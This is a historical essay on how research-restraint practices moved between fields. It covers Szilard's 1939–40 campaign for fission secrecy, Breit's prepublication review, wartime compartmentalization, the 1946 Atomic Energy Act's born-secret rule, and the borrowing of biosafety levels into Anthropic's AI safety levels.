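# How Responsibility Practices Moved from Nuclear Physics to Biology to Computing and AI

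## Responsibility practices in science and what it means for one to move

A responsibility practice is a regular way for researchers to limit the harm their work could do. They may keep results secret, pause a line of research, promise not to use it for certain purposes, submit it to a committee, or carry it out only behind prescribed barriers. Physicists, biologists, computer scientists and AI researchers have all used some of these practices, and one field has occasionally adopted a practice from another.

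The practice of grading precautions by level recently moved from biology to AI. American laboratories that handle germs grade their precautions from one to four, on a scale of biosafety levels. The manual for the scale first came out in 1984, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, still publishes it. In September 2023 Anthropic, a company that develops AI models, issued rules for its own work, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sorted models and their safeguards into "AI safety levels". The company wrote in the policy that it had modelled these levels "loosely" on the biosafety standards. It also noted that the top biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher AI levels covered systems that nobody had yet built.

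The AI levels took their name from biology, along with the idea of matching precautions to danger. A history of such moves has to consider separately what was borrowed, whether it bound anyone, and whether it did any good.

Five areas of work supply nearly all the cases:

- Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium, by a neutron, which releases energy that a reactor can harness and a bomb can let go all at once.
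- Recombinant DNA is DNA that biologists make by joining pieces from different organisms.
- Gain-of-function research, in the sense that matters for safety, means experiments that researchers expect to make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous.
- Computer security is the study of flaws in software and networks, of how attackers exploit them and how defenders close them.
- Today's leading AI models are programs that acquire their abilities by training on huge amounts of data, and the product of the training is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with the file and enough hardware can run.

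### Five practices and what each restrains

Under secrecy, experiments continue, but researchers keep the results from some or all outsiders, either by agreement among themselves or because the law requires it.

A moratorium is an agreement among researchers to temporarily stop one kind of research. Vermeer's 2024 report for the US research organisation RAND, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, distinguishes it from a ban, which is presumed to be permanent. The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser use the word more broadly in *We've Been Here Before*, applying it to the physicist Leo Szilard's 1939 proposal that colleagues stop publishing new results on fission. Szilard's plan would have allowed experiments to continue, so it was a form of secrecy. Aidinoff and Kaiser acknowledge the difference, noting that biologists in the 1970s went further by asking one another to postpone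 the research as well.

A pledge is a public promise by researchers, companies or governments that no law enforces. Those who make one usually continue the research but rule out certain applications, such as weapons.

A review board also restrains experiments, but one at a time. It reads each proposal and must approve it before the work starts or continues. Membership matters because a board of the applicant's colleagues may share the applicant's blind spots. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser, US rules for research on human subjects require at least one member who represents "nonscientific" concerns.

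A containment level restricts the conditions under which an experiment is done. The experiment may go ahead if the laboratory has the right equipment and building and the staff follow set procedures. The trade magazine Lab Manager explains that a biosafety level is the conclusion of a risk assessment, and that two laboratories can properly handle the same organism at different levels, depending on what they do with it, in what volume and at what concentration. The common phrase "level 4 virus" is therefore misleading, because it assigns the level to the organism.

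In real cases, the practices overlap. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work used the pause to draft containment rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference, and a funding agency then built those rules into its own guidelines.

### The norm of openness

All five practices conflict with a norm that scientists learn early, that results should be shared. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave this norm its classic statement in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He argued that a discovery belongs to the scientific community as a common heritage, and that the discoverer keeps only the recognition for it. Merton called this principle "communism", meaning common ownership, and named secrecy as its antithesis.

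If recognition is all that a scientist owns, and recognition depends on publication, then any scientist who withholds research gives up the only reward available. Colleagues may also disapprove. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist who left important discoveries unpublished. Aldous Huxley admired Cavendish's genius but still found such a man "selfish and anti-social". In Merton's account, Cavendish's lack of an ulterior motive did not excuse him. Merton thought that scientists follow the norm because they believe it is right as well as efficient, so a good argument about consequences may not persuade them to set it aside.

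Scientists do not always follow Merton's principle in practice. Mallick's lecture *Counter Norms* pairs it with its opposite, which sociologists call a counter-norm: scientists protect their newest findings so as to be first to publish, patent or apply them. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether a laboratory is withholding a result because it is dangerous or because it is valuable.

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) described AI research as a field with strong habits of sharing, whose members had protested when the publisher of *Nature* started a closed-access journal on machine intelligence. It raised an early concern that laboratories might use the danger of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves, and that less openness would leave control of AI with a few wealthy groups and nations. It also pointed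 out that the field was less open than its reputation suggested, since few laboratories always published a working system, or even the models, data and code needed for a straightforward replication.

Merton's norm treats findings as common property, so secrecy conflicts with it directly. The other practices conflict with it indirectly. A moratorium leaves researchers with no findings to share, and a review board makes them wait. A containment level excludes anyone who cannot afford the required facilities. A pledge rules out some uses of findings, which is perhaps the mildest conflict and may help explain why pledges are so easy to sign.

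### How a practice moves

Political scientists have studied how governments take ideas from one another. *Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000) defines this process as using knowledge about policies, administrative arrangements, institutions and ideas from one political setting, past or present, to develop those in another. The definition also fits scientific fields fairly well. Responsibility practices have mostly moved between fields by three routes.

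People who change fields bring their habits with them. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he started out as a biologist and joined AI in 2014. A career like this shows only that someone had the opportunity to carry a practice into a new field. Showing that Amodei brought the biosafety levels to Anthropic would require other evidence.

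Texts are better evidence, because they have dates and often name the earlier practices they were modeled on. Anthropic's policy is one such text. Another is by Whittlestone and Ovadya, who wrote that their discussion of how AI researchers might publish drew substantially on established practices in biology and computer security.

The third route is analogy, where someone argues that a new technology resembles an old one and should therefore come under similar rules. The largest group of these analogies compares AI with nuclear technology. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and found that many did not propose copying anything. Some used concepts such as deterrence to describe rivalry between states more precisely. Others used nuclear history as a warning, or to show that statesmen had once seriously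 discussed very ambitious schemes. The most popular proposal for copying a nuclear institution is an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, but most of the works that discuss it stress how badly the model fits. Such analogies bring an idea into a new field, but the practice itself has moved only when someone in that field adopts it.

Resemblance alone is weak evidence that one field took a practice from another, because any group of people who fear what a result might do can think of hiding it without a precedent. This report therefore distinguishes documented borrowings from parallels. In a documented borrowing, the people who adopted a practice acknowledge where they found it, or the same people or institutions demonstrably brought it with them from one field to the other. A parallel is a likeness between two fields without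 such evidence. For example, Aidinoff and Kaiser write that the biologists of the 1970s "followed a similar route" to Szilard, a phrase that on its own supports only a parallel.

The test can go wrong in both directions. A habit that someone took from one laboratory to the next may leave no written record, and will then look like a parallel. An author may also cite a respectable precedent for a rule they would have written anyway. Even when a borrowing is documented, the record does not show how much was borrowed. Stone (2017), in *Understanding the transfer of policy failure*, describes a range from straightforward copying, through mixtures of several models, to mere inspiration, and adds that a transfer may be voluntary, coerced or partly both. Anthropic's word "loosely" places the AI safety levels towards the inspiration end, and the company adopted them voluntarily.

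### Judging a transfer

Four questions separate the things that a phrase like "the practice spread to AI" tends to blur:

1. Did anyone in the new field adopt the practice?
2. Did anyone have to obey it?
3. Did it restrain what its authors meant it to restrain?
4. Did the conditions that made it work in the old field hold in the new one?

Adoption is the easiest to establish but the least informative, because a practice can transfer successfully without working. Stone gives the example of performance pay for civil servants, which the US government took over from business in 1978. Governments in Europe and Australia kept adopting it even after evaluators found it largely unsuccessful in the US government.

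A practice borrowed from an older field may not have been binding there, as the biosafety levels show. The CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes itself as advisory and not a regulatory document, though it recognises that some people use it as one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is likewise labelled a "voluntary framework". Lawmakers can later turn one company's voluntary practice into a legal duty for others. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and the frameworks then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

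The third question is deliberately narrower than whether the practice prevented a disaster, because the disaster might not have happened even without it. Hatz relays the same caution from scholars of the nuclear period, who admit that history offers no counterfactuals and that they are reasoning from a single case. But historians can often find out whether the paper stayed unpublished, whether the experiments stopped, or whether the board ever refused anything.

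On the fourth question, Dolowitz and Marsh, as Stone summarises them, trace failed policy transfers to three faults. In an uninformed transfer, the borrowers do not know how well the original worked, or why. An incomplete transfer leaves out something the original depended on. For example, international lenders pressed privatisation on countries that lacked the property law to support it, and the result was often corruption. An inappropriate transfer puts a sound practice into a setting too different for it. All three faults are easier to spot with a list of the conditions the practices depended on, of which five matter most.

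The first is a small number of actors. Secrecy depends heavily on this, since a single laboratory can defeat it by publishing what the others withhold. A moratorium is not much more secure when rivals can gain by ignoring it. The cost of entry is usually what keeps the number small. Vermeer rates that cost as high for nuclear technology and low for both genetic engineering and encryption, the scrambling of data to keep it private.

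The second is a common funder. Whoever pays for research can make rules a condition of the grant, without needing a separate body to enforce them. Aidinoff and Kaiser show the strength and limits of this approach in American biology. The guidelines on recombinant DNA governed researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, and the requirement for human-subjects boards applied to federally funded work. Neither covered privately funded research. That gap matters more in AI, where private companies now play the dominant role. Several of the works in Hatz's review contrast this with nuclear technology, which states controlled from early on.

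The third is physical materials that someone can control. Inspectors can count and guard uranium, but nobody can recall a published equation. Vermeer finds that effective governance has mostly focused on physical things, and that US export controls failed to stop the spread of encryption software. Several works that Hatz reviewed therefore propose advanced computer chips as AI's equivalent of uranium. The comparison only partly works, because chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and the release of a trained model's weights has no counterpart among nuclear hazards.

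The fourth condition, credit for those who hold back, follows from Merton's account of what motivates scientists. Szilard proposed that physicists submit their fission papers to journals as usual, so that the submission date would establish their priority, and that editors withhold the papers until publication was safe. Without such an arrangement, researchers who delay publication for safety risk losing credit for their discoveries to those who don't.

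Szilard's plan lacked the fifth condition, an authority with the power to enforce. Aidinoff and Kaiser say it relied on voluntary compliance. Even an authority with that power may act too late. In 2018 a scientist in China announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes. The work breached ministry regulations, and the scientist later received a three-year prison sentence. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it. Vermeer counts the episode as a failure of governance despite the punishment, which seems right, since the rules were meant to prevent the experiment.

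Vermeer would also treat lasting agreement about how people should develop and use the technology as a very important condition. The controls on encryption worked well while government and industry agreed on them, and broke down after they stopped agreeing. But agreement is hard to observe separately from the compliance it is supposed to explain. By contrast, an observer can count laboratories, follow the grant money or look up who has the power to punish before anyone has decided whether to comply.

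## Physicists try to keep fission secret, 1933–1945

Nuclear physicists tried secrecy first, though for years only Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Germany when Hitler took power, wanted it. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street in September 1933, according to *Leo Szilard*, a biography from the US Department of Energy's OSTI. If a nucleus gave off two neutrons (uncharged particles) when struck by one, those two could strike two more nuclei, the resulting four could strike four more, and so on, releasing energy at every step. Nobody yet knew of an element that would do this.

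Szilard's first precaution was a patent. British law let an inventor assign a weapons patent to the Crown and have it withheld from publication. Historians differ on what he wanted from it. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), treats the patent as the only means a scientist then had of restricting how others used his work. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says Szilard mainly hoped to interest British officials and never thought a patent would stop the Germans.

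Szilard's letters support Weart more than Wellerstein acknowledges. In his correspondence with Cockcroft (1936), Szilard wrote that he did not regard the patents as his property, and that scientists might use them to gain some influence over "a socially dangerous development". He wanted leading physicists, including Ernest Rutherford, Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot, to decide what to do with the patents. The scheme failed. A government department accepted one patent and kept it secret but declined another, which was then published under Szilard's name. On 21 December 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the secret patent because he could not make the process work. Five weeks later he telegraphed to reinstate it.

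In a 1935 letter to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, Szilard had also proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share results in the "dangerous zone" only among themselves. Weart reports that British physicists were cool to the idea. They thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted money from the patents, and they found secrecy in science alien. Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, remembered the proposal differently in July 1945. In the exchange between Groves and Cherwell (1945), he recalled an agreement in which scientists would pledge not to lend themselves to lethal uses of chain reactions. The 1935 letter is better evidence than a memory ten years old, but Szilard may well have talked about both ideas.

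### The attempt of 1939

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the news reached the United States in January. Whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each fission released on average. Each fission uses up one neutron, so if it releases two, half of them must split another nucleus to keep the reaction going, while if it releases three and a half, fewer than a third must.

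Szilard, by then in New York without a job, wanted to reach the two people he thought most likely to think of a chain reaction, Fermi at Columbia University and Joliot in Paris. A feverish cold kept him in bed for a week or more, and by the time he recovered, Fermi had already discussed the possibility at a private meeting in Washington. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week. It was therefore probably too late to hide the idea, but the measurements could still be kept secret because few laboratories could make them.

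Fermi answered the request for secrecy with "Nuts!", according to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. Asked to explain, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Isidor Rabi, a Columbia colleague, objected that ten per cent is not remote when the outcome might kill you. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the danger, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

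Szilard wrote Joliot a very tentative letter on 2 February 1939. He explained that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments", and reported that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing. He promised to cable if they decided anything, but did not ask Joliot to withhold anything in the meantime. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on uranium but not secrecy. No cable came, and Joliot's collaborator Lew Kowarski recalled that the French assumed the Americans had dropped the idea.

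In New York, Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw neutrons coming from split uranium. Fermi's group saw them too. The Columbia physicists put the number at about two per fission, which made a chain reaction barely possible. On 15 March German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. The next day the physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, and a few days later Szilard and Edward Teller met Fermi in Washington to argue for delay. Fermi held that publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he said this was a democracy and he would abide by the majority, which was two to one for delay. He arranged for the journal to hold the papers.

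Almost at once they learned that Joliot, Kowarski and Hans Halban had reported the neutrons in *Nature*. Fermi concluded that there was no secret left. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons, and that if Columbia kept silent, Joliot would eventually have to do the same, because Columbia could read his results while withholding its own. This would have worked only if Joliot had cared more about seeing his rivals' data than about publishing before them. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

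While Pegram deliberated, the émigrés sought support from other physicists. On 31 March, Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a friend of Halban's, signed a telegram to Paris describing the plan. Journals would register papers for priority but delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft in Britain promised support, as did the uranium group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, and Niels Bohr also agreed to take part, though Bohr doubted that anyone could build a bomb or that physicists could keep the matter from soldiers. Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian in the group, urged the British to hurry because the Americans would lose out if they withheld their results and others did not.

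### Why the French refused

The French cabled on 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because the news agency Science Service had told the American press on 24 February about the Carnegie group's work. This was a misunderstanding, since the Carnegie physicists had seen delayed neutrons, which a few of the fragments give off some seconds after fission and which did not indicate whether a chain reaction would work. A second Science Service release made things worse by describing the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie result. Szilard cabled back that the delayed neutrons were harmless and that the Carnegie group had promised to cooperate. Joliot answered that he had studied the question and favoured publishing now.

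On 19 April Joliot wrote to Szilard at more length. He accepted the principle of an agreement, but said it would be effective only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. He added that scientific journals and newspapers had already explained the energy that fission might release, and that these were his only reasons.

They were probably not the only ones. When Weart drew on the later recollections of the French team, he found several more:

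- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy.
- The team expected rivals to break the agreement and take the credit.
- Without credit they might not get the money to develop nuclear power, which they thought much closer than a bomb.
- The request seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia department. A letter from Fermi or Bohr would have carried more weight.
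- They doubted that manuscripts passed around four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

Joliot's refusal also led Pegram to decide that Columbia should publish. According to Szilard, a second misunderstanding contributed to that decision. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that Maurice Goldhaber knew of the Columbia results, and concluded that they had already spread. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy.

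Weart judges that the plan came "within an inch of success". By early April the organisers were close to agreement, with the Paris group the main holdout, but it is less convincing that they were close to keeping fission from the Germans. German physicists were outside the arrangement and free to repeat the experiments, and in June 1939 one of them, Siegfried Flügge, published a calculation that uranium could explode. Even with better luck in the newspapers, the plan would still have been voluntary, and one laboratory could have undone it by publishing.

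### What the April paper set off

On 7 April the French sent *Nature* an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, and the journal printed it on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look considerably easier to achieve than it was.

*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes what followed in Germany. Within days Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk at Göttingen on a "uranium burner", and his superior, Georg Joos, wrote to the education ministry. The ministry convened a meeting on 29 April, where officials decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. The meeting's organiser also banned uranium exports. Separately, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office on 24 April to suggest a nuclear explosive. By the time war broke out, Germany had become the first country with a military office working only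 on fission.

In Britain, George Thomson of Imperial College thought an explosive was unlikely, but that the possibility was too serious to ignore. On 26 April, four days after the paper appeared, the minister for defence coordination asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain as much Belgian uranium as they could.

Given the timing, the French number almost certainly prompted these approaches to government. It is less clear whether silence would have gained more than a few months, since Germany had capable nuclear physicists and had also seen the March paper. But even a few months might have mattered, because war was five months away and physicists in the belligerent countries stopped publishing on fission in September anyway.

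### Breit's committee, 1940

The United States was neutral, and its journals kept printing fission papers. In July 1939 Szilard told Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that they might still be able to set up "a sort of second line of defense". By autumn, with Albert Einstein's help, he had persuaded President Roosevelt to appoint a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs. Szilard asked it to deal with publication as well. He also proposed paying young physicists a supplement for papers they held back, since it would be unfair to expect someone without a reputation to bear that loss unaided. The committee did nothing, and at its meeting on 27 April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

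In February, Szilard had already sent the *Physical Review* a long paper and asked the editor not to print it. The paper calculated that a reactor of uranium and graphite, a form of carbon, would probably work. Weart presents the request as restraint, but Szilard's reminiscences show that it was also a threat. He and Einstein planned to tell the government that the paper would appear unless officials asked him to withhold it and took some action on uranium. Einstein wrote, as planned, that it would be printed unless someone held it up. The tactic helped bring about the April meeting.

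Neutrons from fission move too fast to split much uranium, so a reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. That spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it was very few. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper, but he agreed not to publish after Pegram asked him.

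In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that ordinary uranium, uranium-238, would turn into a new fissile element, later named plutonium, after absorbing neutrons in a reactor. Because plutonium differs chemically from uranium, a bomb-maker can separate it from uranium-238 far more easily than uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions readily. Szilard replied that his paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not exist, and persuaded Turner to withhold his own.

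He could ask only the physicists he knew about to withhold their results. The *Physical Review* of 15 June 1940 published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reporting neptunium, the element that uranium-238 passes through on the way to plutonium. The two had not connected their work with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had found a better way to keep fission research secret. Breit, newly elected to the National Academy of Sciences, argued for censorship at one of its committees and became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium. Without waiting for further authority, he wrote to journal editors and proposed voluntary prepublication review, a check of papers for dangerous content before they appear. Editors would send him papers on fission, and the committee would circulate them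 by mail. It would release the harmless ones and restrict the others to a small circle of researchers. Authors would eventually see their work in print with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks, Weart writes, the committee had imposed "total censorship" on American fission research, without government involvement.

Much of Breit's plan, including the protection of priority, had already been in Szilard's, but the circumstances had changed. Breit wrote as the chairman of an Academy subcommittee, while Szilard had been a guest at Columbia with no post. The plan now had to bind only Americans, since their colleagues in Britain, France and Germany were already silent. As in 1939, nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal and Tate cooperated, so this cannot explain the different outcome. The war explains more. German troops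 were pursuing the French army as the letters went out, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

### Whether the withheld results misled Germany

Weart suggested that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists measured carbon, concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but they never obtained enough of it. In the usual account, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made errors in their January 1941 measurement that the American figure would have exposed.

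Later research has weakened this account. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) re-examines the wartime reports from both countries. Both American and German physicists used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which made all their absorption figures unreliable. The Americans' advantage was purer graphite, which their manufacturers could make from very pure petroleum coke. German graphite was made from coal and contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Bothe's sample contained more boron than any graphite Fermi considered, and would have been impractical in a reactor no matter how accurately he measured it. The journal's publisher, EPJ, describes the German choice as a rational response to material constraints.

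This does not fully rule out Weart's suggestion. If the Americans had published their figure, German physicists would have learned that sufficiently pure carbon works, and they might have tried harder to get some. They would still have needed the industry to purify it and a government willing to pay. In Ord's diagram of the requirements for a bomb, a graphite reactor is one of several routes, all of which require major political commitment. The US government spent about $1.8 billion on its project in the three years after it made that commitment, compared with $15 million in the three years before. The German army gave up its part of the uranium work in early 1942. Secrecy about carbon may have closed off one German route, but there is little reason to think it decided the outcome.

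It also hurt the Allies. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 had committed themselves to heavy water, and the British adopted their view that carbon was a poor choice. According to Weart, the unpublished measurement could have changed their minds too.

Withholding Turner's paper achieved less than Szilard hoped. In July 1940 the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army that uranium-238 in a reactor would yield a new element suitable for an explosive. He thought the element would be neptunium rather than plutonium, but his essential idea was right.

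### A silence that others noticed

Censorship also gave Soviet physicists information. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser, Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed how few fission papers were appearing in the *Physical Review*. They took this as confirmation that the Americans were working on a weapon, and pressed Soviet officials harder to take the subject seriously.

Szilard had reasoned the same way. In April 1940, in a letter drafted to Joliot, he argued for reopening the question of secrecy because of reports that Germany had stopped publishing on uranium and was working on it in secret. The secrecy he proposed for American physicists would have sent the Germans the same signal.

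It is uncertain how much the signal helped the Soviet Union. According to Ord, the Soviet programme lost priority after the German invasion of 1941 and still had only about 20 scientists in 1943. Spies in the American and British projects later supplied far more information than an absence of papers could. Still, Breit's procedure had the same weakness as Szilard's original plan. A committee could hide what a paper said, but any regular reader of the journal could notice that papers in a busy field had stopped appearing.

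### From self-censorship to compartments

Wellerstein describes how censorship changed gradually between 1939 and 1943. Individuals first censored themselves, then the journals censored for the community, then civilian government agencies took over, and finally the army did. He considers the self-censorship campaign Szilard's most important contribution in these years, more important than the famous letter to Roosevelt, because it got physicists thinking about security and created the review system that the government absorbed. This borrowing is documented, since the same people and procedure moved from the journals into the government. The army added its own practices, some of which Aidinoff and Kaiser trace to the Espionage Act of 1917.

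The arrangement soon worked against Szilard. In the spring of 1940 Briggs proposed to leave him and Fermi out of a meeting on uranium because the matter was secret. In June Briggs dissolved an advisory group that both men belonged to, explaining that Congress might object if the government spent money on advice from people who were not long-standing American citizens.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the army's bomb programme, went further with compartmentalization, a rule that each worker learned only what the job required. Szilard's plans had all kept results from outsiders but let the participating laboratories read one another's work. Scientists on the project thought they could get nothing done without talking, and many ignored the rule, as Weart recounts in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spencer Weart's Interview* (2018). Szilard complained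 about the rule to Lindemann during the war. Yet when Lindemann asked about a point that had come out of their work at Oxford, Szilard refused to answer because he now worked for the American government.

The people who set up the early secrecy expected it to be temporary. Even military planners thought most of it would end soon after the war, but Congress made it permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

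### Objections from inside the project, 1944–1945

Many of the scientists had joined the project to forestall a German bomb. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany would not build one, and Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left for that reason. He agreed not to discuss his motives with colleagues, so his departure could not serve as an example to them.

Others tried to influence how the government used the weapon. In June 1945 the Franck Report, written by a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, called for a demonstration before any attack on Japan. Its seven signatories were James Franck, who chaired the committee, Donald Hughes, James Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, Joyce Stearns and Szilard. The government referred the question to a panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who replied that they saw "no acceptable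 alternative to direct military use".

Szilard then wrote a petition, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) follows through several drafts. The first opposed any use of the bomb. In the last, dated 17 July 1945, Szilard and 69 others argued that an attack could not be justified until the United States had published its surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. Counts of those who signed one version or another range from 65 to 150.

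Compartmentalization limited the number of objectors to the bomb's use, because most workers did not know they were making a bomb. At Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, workers signed the petition until military authorities stopped it, saying it revealed that a usable weapon existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Teller out of circulating it, saying that scientists had no business applying such political pressure.

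Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August and then sent it to the office of the Secretary of War, who was in Europe with President Truman. An assistant filed it as secret, and neither man saw it. Few of the signers kept working on weapons after the war. Many could not get a security clearance, and others no longer wanted the work.

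## Secrecy law, scientists' movements and biological containment, 1945–1972

By the end of the war an army secrecy system had replaced the physicists' self-censorship, and Congress had to decide what should come next. Senator Brien McMahon introduced the first bill in December 1945. He wanted to free basic science and let a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, restrict only related technical information. Hewlett (1980), the Energy Department's chief historian, recounts in *The "Born-Classified" Concept in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* how four months of hearings reversed this approach. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada alarmed the senators, who also gave up trying to separate basic science from technical information. The Secretary of War told them that the Espionage Act did not cover information that private people discovered independently. By April 1946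 the bill's "Dissemination of Information" section had become "Control of Information".

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except data that the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish. Such data was secret without any official classifying it. The New York City Bar Association later called it "born secret", in contrast to other defence information, which is "born free" until someone classifies it. Disclosing restricted data could bring ten years in prison if the person had reason to believe it would injure the United States or help another country. A jury could recommend death for someone who meant to injure the United States.

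Congress was continuing the army's wartime controls. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how the army had expanded the security system of a civilian research agency, which had adopted Army and Navy procedures. The Act's secrecy rule therefore owed more to military secrecy than to Breit's committee, which had reviewed only the papers that editors chose to send it. The Act also applied to facts that nobody had yet written down.

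### How secrets got out again

Everything from the wartime project started out secret and had to be released piece by piece. The War Department published a general history, the Smyth Report, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, officials thought releasing some information would make it easier to protect the rest. In November 1945, General Groves asked Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser, to work out a release policy with a committee that included Oppenheimer and Lawrence.

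The committee was sceptical of the system it was designing. Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who became one of the reviewers, quoted the committee's report in *Physics Today* in 1950. Its members did not believe that hiding scientific information could add to national security in the long term. They wrote that close control made sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the country "disastrously" perhaps twenty years later.

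The declassification rules divided information into three classes. Basic science, medical research and general instruments could be released at once. The nuclear properties of certain isotopes and the theory of production plants would stay secret until international events allowed their release. Weapon designs and stockpile figures would stay secret until the threat of atomic war receded. A laboratory director submitted a paper, a scientist checked it against a secret guide, and a central office decided whether to release it. By the end of 1946 the reviewers had declassified about 500 documents, which many outside scientists thought trivial. Declassification sped up after 1948, when the Atomic Energy Commission opened whole fields of research. In 1949 it declassified 1,250 papers, 60 per cent of them without going through the central office.

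Scientists made most of these judgements, which Manley describes as awkward. For example, if physicists before the war had measured a nuclear constant to within ten per cent, they had to decide whether the project's value, good to two per cent, should stay secret. A rival might also learn something just from seeing which laboratory had measured it. Papers on policy were harder to release than technical ones. An employee's article about the hydrogen bomb could pass through a dozen offices and end up with the President, to be released "if it has not expired along the route". If an outsider wrote the article, the Commission refused to comment because a comment might reveal something secret.

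### The case for the rule, and private research

The defenders mainly argued that a new discovery about nuclear weapons might be too dangerous to leave uncontrolled while officials decided whether to classify it. This was a reasonable argument, and the gas centrifuge provided a good example in 1960. Several American companies wanted to develop the machine, which spins uranium gas to separate out the fissionable uranium-235. Commission staff feared that centrifuges would let countries make bomb material cheaply in small plants that were easy to hide. They also worried that scientists who had worked on secret projects would take their ideas to private employers.

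The Commission extended its rules to these companies even if they had never seen any government data, and then spent five years trying to write a general regulation for private research. In March 1965 the Commission's lawyer concluded that limiting speech was a reasonable use of government power when the common defence required it. A few months later, a Justice Department lawyer doubted that Congress would have taken such a drastic step without saying so, and in 1967 the bar association objected that the regulation violated the right to free speech. In January 1969 the commissioners were still not convinced that they had the authority to issue the regulation, and they shelved the draft.

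Quist reports that in the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies to stop their centrifuge research, and all four did. The fear behind the request was sound, since Pakistan later built its bomb programme on centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan took from a Dutch company. But those designs were European, so American secrecy law could not have protected them.

The press mostly complied as well. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. The government has sued a private publisher only once, in 1979, when it obtained an injunction against *The Progressive*. It dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court reviewed the rule. The Energy Department last applied the rule to private work in 2001, and *Nuclear Secrecy*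 (Secrecy News, 2021) still called it "constitutionally questionable".

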